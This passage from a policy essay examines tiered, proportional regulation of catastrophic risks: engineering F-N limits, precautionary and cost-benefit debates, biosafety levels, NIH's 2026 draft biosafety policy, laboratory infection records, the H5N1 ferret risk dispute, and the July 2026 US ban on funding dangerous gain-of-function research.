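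Some nuclear specialists reject this kind of analysis, arguing that every reactor is different and the industry learns from each accident. Wheatley and his co-authors reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn. This reply is reasonable for small and medium accidents, where data are plentiful, but weaker for the few disasters that determine the average. Still, if the suspicion about the reforms is correct, regulators can steadily reduce ordinary accidents without reducing most of the expected harm.

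### Severity in engineering limits

Engineers who regulate chemical plants and similar sites have long set stricter limits on more severe accidents. They plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, with both axes logarithmic, and draw a line that the plant's curve should not cross. The line's slope sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. Accidents killing 100 or more people may happen a tenth as often as those killing 10 or more if the slope is −1, and only a hundredth as often if it is −2.

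Britain's limit comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its workplace safety regulator. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took the figure from the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an HSE circular for inspectors that has since been withdrawn, extended this point into a line with a slope of −1, or 10⁻²/N a year for N or more deaths. The traditional Dutch guide value for hazardous installations is 10⁻³/N² a year, a slope of −2.

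| Deaths | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. These ratios exaggerate the practical difference, because the British line marks only where risk becomes intolerable. Below it, operators must still reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The circular mentions a suggested disproportion factor of up to 10, so an operator close to the limit might have to spend ten pounds to prevent one pound's worth of harm. Where the risk is low, good practice is normally enough. The British system is therefore tiered, and proportional within its middle tier.

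The two slopes correspond to tail indices. A plant exactly on the British line at every size of accident would have α = 1, so each tenfold range of severity could contribute the same number of expected deaths. On the Dutch line it would have α = 2, and small accidents would contribute nearly all the expected deaths. The steeper slope amounts to treating one accident with 100 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. One can defend this by saying that a great disaster overwhelms hospitals and destroys whole communities, or object that each victim's death is just as bad in a small accident. The withdrawn circular noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and it preferred that expected deaths guide judgments.

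Neither line is much use for the worst technologies. At Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, the British line would permit an event at most once in 120 billion years, and the Dutch line would permit a frequency many orders of magnitude lower. No engineer could demonstrate that an activity met either standard. HSE confines its criterion to major industrial installations and doubts that it is valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

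### Infinite averages and the risk of ruin

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed an extreme case of the fat-tail problem in climate change. His "dismal theorem" rests on two assumptions. The first is that economists have too few data to know how variable the effects of warming are. Allowing for that ignorance fattens the tail of their forecast, even if the underlying variation follows a bell curve. The second is that the value of an extra dollar, which is higher for people who have less, rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value is proportional to 1/c², for example, where c is consumption, it grows a hundredfold each time consumption falls tenfold.

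With a fat-tailed forecast, the probability of ever deeper falls does not shrink fast enough to offset this growth. The expected value of a dollar guaranteed to the future is then infinite, and people today should be willing to give up almost anything to provide it. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. Putting a finite value on the survival of civilization removes it, but the right amount to spend then depends heavily on that value.

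William Nordhaus, who built a well-known economic model of climate change, replied that a fat tail alone does not produce the result. The value of consumption must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and people do not behave as if it does, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. Taken at face value, the theorem would commit a society to spending almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of total ruin. Nordhaus seems right about the infinity, but a weaker version of Weitzman's warning still holds, because a cost-benefit analysis with a cap can give almost any answer, depending on where the analyst sets it.

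Nassim Taleb and several co-authors draw a more drastic conclusion in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They would keep cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. Where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, they would instead require an activity's proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

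They argue mainly from repetition. A gamble with a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable once, but the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 such gambles and over 99 per cent after 50,000. They also measure harm by how long it lasts, so they treat permanent harm as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. On these grounds they call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they think could do harm worldwide. They are less worried about nuclear energy, whose potential harm they regard as comparatively limited. For them to invoke the principle, a fat-tailed harm must also be able to spread.

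The argument from repetition holds only if the risk does not shrink. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every year, the total chance of ruin over all future years stays below 1 in 5,000. A society that takes a small risk now and uses the benefits to become safer differs from a gambler who keeps making the same bet.

Sunstein (2003) raised an older and broader objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argued that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, because inaction and strict regulation both create risks. He thought people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of those risks. For instance, they notice losses more than missed benefits and trust nature more than they should.

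Taleb and his co-authors avoid much of this by confining the principle to ruin, which few activities threaten. But they have no good answer when either choice could lead to ruin. An experiment on a dangerous virus might start a pandemic, or it might lead to the vaccine that stops one. A world authority strong enough to stop every attacker might become a permanent tyranny. Anyone choosing between such options has to compare their probabilities, however rough the estimates.

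### Rules between averaging and prohibition

The law professor Daniel Farber offers a rule that needs no probabilities for the outcomes in between. As The Regulatory Review's *The “α-Precautionary Principle”* explains it, a regulator picks the worst and the best outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and then decides how pessimistic to be. Farber calls the weight on the worst case α, but it has nothing to do with the tail index, so call it w instead:

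harm to plan for = w × (worst-case harm) + (1 − w) × (best-case harm)

In Farber's climate example, the worst case is a loss of $1,000 trillion and the best case is a gain of $1 trillion. Even a very optimistic regulator, who gives the worst case a weight (w) of 0.01, should plan for a loss of about $9 trillion, which is enough to justify serious spending on prevention. But Farber would not delay research on nanotechnology, where the possible benefits are also large.

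The rule makes value judgments visible. Non-experts can argue about w, and a central office can set the same benchmark for every agency. But most of the difficulty now lies in choosing the worst case. If the worst case were a loss of $100 trillion, the same weights would give a loss of $10 billion, 900 times less than the earlier result. Deciding whether an outcome is plausible enough to count still requires a judgment about probability, so Farber's rule simplifies the probability estimate but doesn't entirely eliminate it.

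Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, accept that catastrophes are fat-tailed and hard to predict, but they base the remedy on who causes a catastrophe and who suffers from it. In the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP alone was in charge and most of the victims had no part in the decision, so the threat of having to pay damages could have influenced the people making the decisions. Billions of people contribute to climate change and also suffer from it, so suing any one of them would achieve little and a tax on emissions makes more sense. The damage to the ozone layer also involved billions of consumers, but only a few producers made the chemicals responsible, and their concerted action kept the losses relatively modest.

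They conclude that governments need a mix of regulation, liability, taxes, insurance and public information that varies with the hazard. They would reduce each risk until a further reduction costs as much as it is worth, rather than try to eliminate catastrophes, but they concede that the probabilities needed for this calculation are very hard to assess. Their examples show why regimes should not sort hazards by size alone. Two activities with the same expected harm may need quite different controls if one depends on a few producers and the other on everyone.

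*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a way to use cost-benefit analysis for extreme risks when the estimates are uncertain. It would amend Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to federal agencies on evaluating regulations. Agencies would still have to quantify the costs and benefits of a rule that bears on catastrophic risk, but they would also have to give a rigorous justification in words, especially where the case rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

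The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that people can only tell stories about novel catastrophes, not assign probabilities to them. Phillips-Robins answers with Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had probabilities whether or not they admit it. A pedestrian at a crossing must decide whether to wait or go, and an agency that leaves a risk alone has also made a decision. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle as theoretically unjustified and too vague to guide action, and adds that cost-benefit analysis is too entrenched in American government to replace.

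The argument shows that regulators cannot avoid implicit probabilities, but it does not show that those probabilities are reliable. A pedestrian's sense of traffic comes from thousands of crossings, and nobody has comparable experience of engineered pandemics. The written reasons therefore matter. If an official must explain where a one-in-a-million estimate came from, critics can challenge the explanation and may find that a colleague's equally defensible estimate would have put the activity in another tier.

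### Misclassification

Mistakes in assigning tiers matter far more when harm is fat-tailed. Suppose a regulator places a thousand research projects in its lowest tier, and each carries 0.01 expected deaths a year, for a total of 10. Another project has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people and belongs in the top tier, but the regulator puts it in the lowest tier too. That project adds 100 expected deaths a year, which makes the lowest tier eleven times as dangerous as it should be, even though the regulator classified 99.9 per cent of the projects correctly.

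Experience is unlikely to reveal the mistake. The chance that the project causes a disaster within fifty years is about 1 in 2,000, so its safety record will almost certainly look as good as its neighbours'. Universal surveillance would not solve the problem either, because the people watching would still need to know which projects to stop.

To be safe, the regulator could move every project to the top tier, but the added controls would cost money. Viscusi and Zeckhauser value preventing one expected death at about $9 million. At that value, strict controls that prevented 99 per cent of the harm from the misfiled project would be worth roughly $890 million a year. A regulator who did not know which project was dangerous could therefore justify strict controls on all of them only if they cost less than about $890,000 per project per year, including the value of the research lost.

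Reviewing the files again would be much better value for money. If the second review cost $10,000 per project and had a 50% chance of finding the dangerous one, the regulator would spend $10 million and gain an expected $445 million in the first year alone.

Reviewers can also start by asking how many people the project could kill at worst, which is easier than estimating a tiny probability. Suppose a regulator puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million when it is really one in a hundred. If the project physically cannot kill more than 100 people, the expected toll is still at most one death a year. If it involves a pathogen that could kill 10 million, the regulator will expect 10 deaths a year when the correct figure is 100,000.

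## Biosafety levels: containment matched to the hazard

For half a century, laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have used tiers to judge how much harm an experiment could do before it begins. A reviewer looks up the organism's risk group, assesses the risks of the planned procedure, and then chooses one of four biosafety levels. Each level specifies working practices, equipment and building design.

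### From the organism to the level

The risk group describes the organism. In the American scheme, according to a National Research Council workshop summary, group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Agents in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease. A treatment or vaccine may exist for group 3 agents but usually does not for group 4 agents, such as Ebola virus.

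The group number combines several properties that can vary independently. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, yet the American list puts the virus in group 2, presumably because there is an effective vaccine and people rarely infect one another. HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are in group 3.

The next step is a risk assessment, which in WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Needles, fine droplets in the air, animals that bite, and large volumes of the microbe can all raise the probability. Genetic changes can make the organism more or less dangerous than its parent. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's health preparedness agency, says laboratories should do a risk assessment for every experimental protocol.

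The assessment leads to one of four levels, and each adds to the precautions of the one below:

| Level | Typical hazard | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard good practice | Coats and gloves | Bench and sink |
| 2 | Moderate danger if inhaled, swallowed or spilled on skin | Limited access, warning signs, care with sharp objects | Ventilated safety cabinet for work that splashes or makes droplets | Steam sterilizer for waste |
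| 3 | Potentially lethal infection through the air | Controlled access, decontamination of all waste and laboratory clothing | Cabinet for all open work, respirators as needed | Double doors, air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
| 4 | Often fatal infection through the air, with no vaccine or treatment | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with dedicated air systems |

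Risk groups classify organisms, while biosafety levels apply to the work done with them, so different work with the same organism can require different levels. People easily confuse the two because both run from 1 to 4. Members of the biosafety committee at the University of Maryland, Baltimore, told the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that the two are often synonymous and that using one term would cause less confusion, according to NIH's summary of the meeting (NIH, 2026).

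For example, Biosafety Level 2 is normally enough for testing a patient's swab for the virus that causes COVID-19. A technician mixes the sample with a chemical that breaks the virus apart, then uses a PCR test to copy and detect its genetic material. The virus never multiplies, and the main danger is a splash or a puff of droplets when the technician opens the tube.

Now suppose a researcher wants live virus from the same swab to test a drug. She adds the sample to living cells, and within days the flask may contain millions of infectious particles per millilitre. Dropping the flask would be far more dangerous than dropping the swab, and during the pandemic American guidance called for level 3 for such work. People ran rapid tests for the same virus at home. WHO cites this range of settings as a reason not to equate risk group with biosafety level, and adds that matching precautions to the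 task makes better use of limited resources.

Some laboratories do not fit the four levels. The National Research Council mentions facilities that describe themselves as "BSL-2 enhanced" or "BSL-3+" because they have added precautions from the level above. This flexibility means that an outsider who hears that a laboratory works at level 3 may not know exactly which precautions it takes.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

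The four levels grew partly out of a dispute over genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They graded the estimated risk of experiments as minimal, low, moderate or high, and recommended containment to match. They also recommended postponing a few experiments.

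NIH turned these recommendations into binding Guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. In 1984 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a manual that applied four levels to microbiology in general. The current edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, stresses in its foreword that it is advisory and that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. By contrast, institutions must follow the Guidelines to receive NIH money.

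This history left a gap in the Guidelines, which apply only to research that uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material, however dangerous the organism is. In an example from the website Granted AI (2026), they cover a laboratory that uses a plasmid to make a harmless fluorescent protein but not one that grows an unmodified group 2 pathogen. Many institutions have closed the gap voluntarily, but the federal rule still classifies research by method first and then by danger.

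### The 2026 draft policy

On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that can spread and cause brain disease). It would bind every institution that receives any NIH money, even for projects that someone else funds. NIH would encourage other laboratories to follow the policy but could not require them to.

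The scientist in charge of a project would make the first risk assessment. The institution's biosafety committee would then make its own. The committee needs at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community. How much further review a project needs would depend on its risk:

| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| One committee member or a small subgroup | Unmodified group 2 agents, modified group 1 agents, well-understood cell lines |
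| The institution's committee | Group 3 and 4 agents, many genetically modified viruses, prions, the most dangerous toxins |
| NIH and the committee | Agents with no risk group or recommended level, first requests to handle group 3 or 4 agents at lower containment |

A project goes to NIH when nobody has yet set a containment level for the work or when an institution wants to use a lower level than the usual one, not simply because the work is dangerous. A local committee could approve work with Ebola virus by itself, provided the work stayed at the usual level and met the separate federal rules for pathogens that could serve as weapons. Limiting NIH review to these cases is a sensible use of a small central staff, since local committees have the least experience with work that has no set level and the strongest temptation to save money when an institution wants a lower one.

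The rules would become lighter for low-risk work. According to NIH's (2026) table of the changes, committees currently cannot delegate reviews, and they need NIH's approval to lower the containment of any project. Under the draft, they could lower it themselves for group 2 agents, and for group 3 or 4 agents where NIH had already approved the change. NIH would publish its decisions so that institutions need not ask the same question again. The institution would handle minor incidents itself, such as a mouse bite at level 2, unless someone needed treatment specific to the microbe. It would have to notify NIH of a suspected laboratory infection within 24 hours, and every incident report, major or minor, would go on a public website.

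The draft also covers organisms that nobody has classified. NIH would have to set the containment level for a new agent before a committee could approve work on it, and researchers could not assume that an unlisted organism belonged in group 1. For an organism assembled from several sources, reviewers would start from the highest risk group among the sources, assume that every sequence works as it did in its original host, and consider whether the combination could be more hazardous than its parts.

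This is a better default than treating the unknown as harmless, but it depends on someone noticing that the agent is new. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, points out that a familiar organism can acquire an unfamiliar property. A listed virus already has a risk group, even when an experiment might make it spread more easily, and the draft sends most work on modified viruses to the local committee. NIH would see the proposal beforehand only if the result counted as a "novel" agent or the experiment fell under the July 2026 ban on federal funding for the most dangerous research.

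NIH considered more than two hundred comments before it wrote the draft, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Members of the American Society for Microbiology suggested that institutions should sometimes be able to lower containment themselves and that local safety officers should have more autonomy (NIH, 2026). The campaign group Biosafety Now said NIH could do more to review individual projects, and wanted a policy that applied universally and had a basis in law (NIH, 2026). The professional body ABSA International (2026) recommended three tiers of review much like those NIH later proposed, along with a common framework for assessing risk that would apply regardless of who funds the research.

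NIH accepted much of what the microbiologists had suggested about lowering containment for group 2, but kept the first decision on groups 3 and 4 for itself. The campaigners did not get rules that bound everyone, because a funding agency's main sanction is to withhold money, which has little effect on companies that don't apply for it.

NIH also asked in the draft whether risk groups are still a useful starting point when researchers alter the organism's genes. ABSA International had already argued for keeping them as one element of the assessment. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

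### Recorded infections and escapes

A laboratory worker caught typhoid in 1885, a year after scientists first cultured the bacterium that causes it. The National Research Council cites surveys that documented over 4,000 laboratory infections between 1930 and 1978, 168 of them fatal, and over 1,200 between 1978 and 1999, 22 of them fatal. Recorded deaths fell from about 3.5 a year to about one, even as the number of laboratories grew. Better safety cabinets, more careful habits, vaccines and antibiotics probably account for much of the decline.

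These totals can't be converted into rates because nobody knows how many people were doing the work. They are also probably too low, since a worker with a fever may never connect it with the laboratory and institutions have little reason to publicise mistakes. NIH hopes to learn more from a new national centre that would receive confidential reports of near misses. It promises not to use these reports against an institution unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment.

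CDC researchers Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) reviewed American reports of incidents with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most tightly. They found 11 laboratory infections from 2004 to 2010, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. Four of the infections happened in level 3 laboratories, over about 2,000 laboratory-years of work, or roughly one infection per 500 laboratory-years.

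Comparing such rates is a poor way to rank the levels, because a level 4 laboratory handles more dangerous organisms than a level 2 laboratory, trains its staff more thoroughly and is more likely to investigate a fever. No level has eliminated infections. In 2004 a Russian scientist at a maximum-containment laboratory in Siberia died after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus.

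The SARS virus escaped from laboratories at several biosafety levels soon after the 2003 epidemic ended. A student in Singapore caught it in a level 3 laboratory where he was studying a different virus, because his samples were contaminated. A researcher in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill in a level 4 laboratory. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing in 2004, two laboratory workers caught SARS, and the disease spread to seven other people, one of whom died. Investigators traced the Beijing infections to virus that staff had taken out of high containment because they believed they had killed it, so the doors, cabinets and air systems designed to contain it gave no protection.

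In 1978, after vaccination had ended natural transmission of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. She died, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Nobody has established for certain how the virus reached Parker. Tracing and vaccinating her contacts stopped the outbreak.

The year before, an H1N1 influenza virus that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. A virus circulating in people or animals would have accumulated many mutations by then, so this one had almost certainly been stored in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), consider a vaccine trial that went wrong a more likely source than a laboratory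 accident. If they are right, stricter laboratory containment might not have prevented the outbreak.

By one estimate, the 1977 pandemic killed about 700,000 people. That figure is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, this one event killed more than 3,000 times as many people as the 190 fatal laboratory infections in the two surveys. As with nuclear accidents, most of the expected harm may remain even if ordinary laboratory infections decline.

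### The dispute over transmissible influenza

A controversy over bird flu research prompted attempts to calculate the risk of a laboratory pandemic. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know which mutations could help it spread between people, so that health authorities could watch for them in nature.

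The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of such work in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their method multiplies three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = probability of a laboratory infection × probability that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the resulting pandemic

One estimate of the risk that a laboratory starts a pandemic begins with the American select-agent record, which shows four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at level 3, or 0.2 per cent a year. Models of how an outbreak grows from a single case put the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a probability of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a year. The final estimate was between 2,000 and 1.4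 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Both ends roughly follow from assuming that the virus infects a third of the world's population, which was 7 billion at the time. If it kills 1 per cent of those infected, about 23 million people die, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of that amounts to 2,300 expected deaths. If it kills 60 per cent, as H5N1 did among confirmed patients, about 1.4 billion die, and a 1-in-1,000 chance amounts to 1.4 million expected deaths. The final range is 700-fold, mostly because of uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be, which records of laboratory accidents cannot reduce.

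Lipsitch and Inglesby checked the infection rate against data from the high-containment laboratories of an NIH institute. Staff there had three infections in 634,500 working hours, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. This is a rate per worker, so the risk for a laboratory with several staff would be higher than the select-agent figure.

The select-agent figure may be too high for a single laboratory. The National Research Council reports that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to handle select agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. If the growth was steady, that is more than 6,000 laboratory-years, three times the figure Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Their figure averages 292 a year, so it probably counts institutions, many of which have several laboratories. Using the larger figure would cut their result to about a third, or roughly 600 to 400,000 expected deaths,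 although accounting for unreported infections would raise it again.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that Lipsitch and Inglesby had applied an average for all sorts of level 3 laboratories to a facility that was far safer than average. The infections behind the average involved bacteria and fungi, not influenza. His staff worked at level 3 with additional safeguards. They handled infected animals in sealed, negative-pressure enclosures, wore respirators and were vaccinated against H5N1, and the facility had antiviral drugs and isolation plans in case of an exposure. Taking these measures into account, he calculated that his work would lead to an infection that spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years.

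Part of this objection is sound. The biosafety system is based on the idea that risk depends on the particular work, so an average over other organisms and procedures is a crude guide to the risk at one well-run influenza laboratory. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air also did not die of it, which is evidence against the highest assumed death rates, though results in ferrets may not carry over to humans.

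His figure of 33 billion years is much harder to believe. It is more than twice the age of the universe, and reaching it requires multiplying many small probabilities as if the safeguards failed independently. Suppose an enclosure fails to protect a worker once in 1,000 years, a respirator fails in one exposure out of 1,000, and the vaccine fails in one person out of ten. If these failures are independent, an infection occurs once in 10 million years on average. But suppose that once in 10,000 years someone mistakes live virus for dead virus, as the staff in Beijing did, and takes it to an ordinary bench. Only the vaccine then protects the worker, so this error causes an infection once in 100,000 years on average, a hundred times as often as the independent failures do.

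Experience could not confirm such a low risk either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of infection is below 1 in 10,000, a group of similar laboratories would need about 30,000 laboratory-years without an infection. The record Lipsitch and Inglesby used was not very relevant. Fouchier's description was relevant, but he had almost no record to test it against. The record still seems the safer starting point. A regulator could then lower the estimated risk for a laboratory with extra safeguards, but not by a factor of many millions.

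### When protecting the worker is not enough

Biosafety levels protect the public as well as the staff. At level 3, inward airflow and waste treatment keep microbes inside the building. But an infected worker who feels well can still carry them into the community. For most pathogens this matters little, because the worker is the only patient or infects only a few others.

If two laboratories at level 3 each have a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per year, their expected harm still depends on what they study. A laboratory studying tularaemia, a bacterial disease that does not spread between people, would cause 0.00004 expected deaths a year if one treated patient in fifty dies. A laboratory studying a transmissible influenza virus would cause 2,000 on the lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby, which is 50 million times as many.

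The risk groups partly obscure this difference. Both NIH and WHO have defined group 3 as posing high risk to the individual but low risk to the community, yet NIH's group 3 includes some influenza viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Under the 2026 draft, "rate of transmission" is one of many factors that determine an organism's group. NIH (2026) reported that investigators at a New England focus group in February 2026 disagreed about whether it should be. Leaving it out would make sense if risk groups were used only to show workers how to avoid infection, but a committee that has to protect the public must consider it.

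NIH has special rules for the most worrying influenza viruses. Experiments with strains that contain genes from the 1918 virus, the H2N2 virus that circulated from 1957 to 1968, or certain H5N1 viruses must be done at biosafety level 3 with enhancements, and the laboratory must have an occupational health plan. Airflow controls and sealed doors cannot stop an infected worker from carrying the virus outside, so the plan can include vaccination, prompt testing and isolation after an exposure.

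The obvious alternative is to move the work to level 4. That would be costly, since only about two dozen level 4 laboratories were working worldwide in 2011. The accidents in Siberia and Taiwan also show that people become infected at level 4. Even if the move made infections a hundred times rarer, the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby would fall only to between 20 and 14,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. On those figures, an experiment would need to have very large benefits to be worth doing at any of the four levels.

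## Prohibition as the top tier: pathogen research, mirror life and superintelligence

If an experiment would be too dangerous even in a level 4 laboratory, the only stricter rule is a ban. The Asilomar scientists came close to recommending a ban in 1975, when they advised postponing a few experiments. In 2026 the US government stopped federal funding for a whole class of pathogen research, and two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual ability.

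### When no safeguard is enough

A ban can be the strictest tier of a proportional regime. Let H be the expected harm from an experiment without safeguards, r the fraction of that harm that remains under the best available safeguards, and B the value of the results. Leaving aside what the safeguards cost, the experiment is worth doing only if

B > r × H

Safeguards never reduce r to zero, so if H is large enough, r × H exceeds any plausible benefit. Work on transmissible influenza may be such a case. Even at biosafety level 4, each laboratory might cause 20 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. At the earlier value of $9 million per death, it would have to produce $180 million to $126 billion in benefits every year to offset those deaths.

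That is possible, because the research may also save lives. If a year's work had a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a vaccine that prevented 23 million deaths, it would save 230 lives on average. This would justify the research if the true figure were at the bottom of the range, but not if it were at the top.

Regulators may also distrust the estimate of r. Suppose a laboratory calculates that r is 1 in a million, but reviewers see a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory has overlooked something and r is actually 1 in 100. Averaged over both possibilities, the reviewers' estimate is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the laboratory's figure. Another door or air filter would hardly lower the reviewers' estimate, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

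A ban of this kind is much narrower than global preventive control. If only a few hundred laboratories can do the forbidden work, the authorities can watch those laboratories and leave everyone else alone. But a ban would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. At most it could stop respectable scientists from developing and publishing methods that such people might copy.

### The July 2026 policy

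The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a microbe in a way that gives it a new or stronger ability. The ban applies to work with a microbe, toxin or other harmful biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

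1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

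The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a trade loss involving an important farm commodity. Both harms are far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, so the prohibited tier includes many gray balls. The ferret experiments of Fouchier and Kawaoka would almost certainly be prohibited under the fourth outcome.

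A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Experts would generally have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not qualify. Agencies may fund work in this class only after an independent review body has checked that it does not belong in the prohibited class.

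The scientist first decides which class, if any, her proposal belongs to, and certifies this in writing. If it may belong to either class, she and a committee at her institution analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the research, the scientist and committee also write a plan for preventing a prohibited outcome. The independent body then aims to make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days in urgent cases such as a declared public health emergency.

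A biosafety committee usually responds to a more dangerous experiment by requiring more containment. Under this policy, the plan must change the experiment itself. A team studying how influenza becomes resistant to a drug might have proposed growing the virus in the drug until a resistant strain emerged, which is the third outcome. It could instead study the drug's effect on a single viral protein, without using live virus.

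Each year the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, in which scientists certify that their proposals belong to neither class. At that rate, a scientist who filed one false attestation would have a 25 per cent chance of an audit, and one who filed five would have a 76 per cent chance of at least one. But the policy sets no minimum, so the real odds could be much lower. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to a scientist who fails to notice that an experiment has unexpectedly entered the prohibited class. One who does notice must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

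The deadlines run from 20 July. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. An earlier suspension of funding for potential research stays in force until the agencies finish their own tasks.

The policy binds only institutions that receive federal money. Each year, they must also report any privately funded work in either class, but the policy does not forbid that work. The government only encourages companies and institutes without federal funding to follow similar procedures. In a footnote, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation, and it leaves private research to a working group.

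Most purely computational work also remains legal and eligible for funding, even when it involves designing a new pathogen, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list "of concern". The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. This is a reasonable place to draw the line because a design file cannot itself infect anyone, although the design may be a large part of the work, and a laboratory not covered by the policy could use the file to make the organism.

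### Too vague, too strict or too lax

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research of this kind and praised its enforcement and independent reviews (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The government mainly argues that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. The influenza figures make this a strong argument for prohibiting at least a few experiments.

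Critics doubt that there are as many clear cases as the definition implies. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the forbidden categories broadly and that shutting down this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. That is good advice for most pathogens, but it is less convincing for a transmissible virus that could kill millions, because the expected harm may be large even in the best facility.

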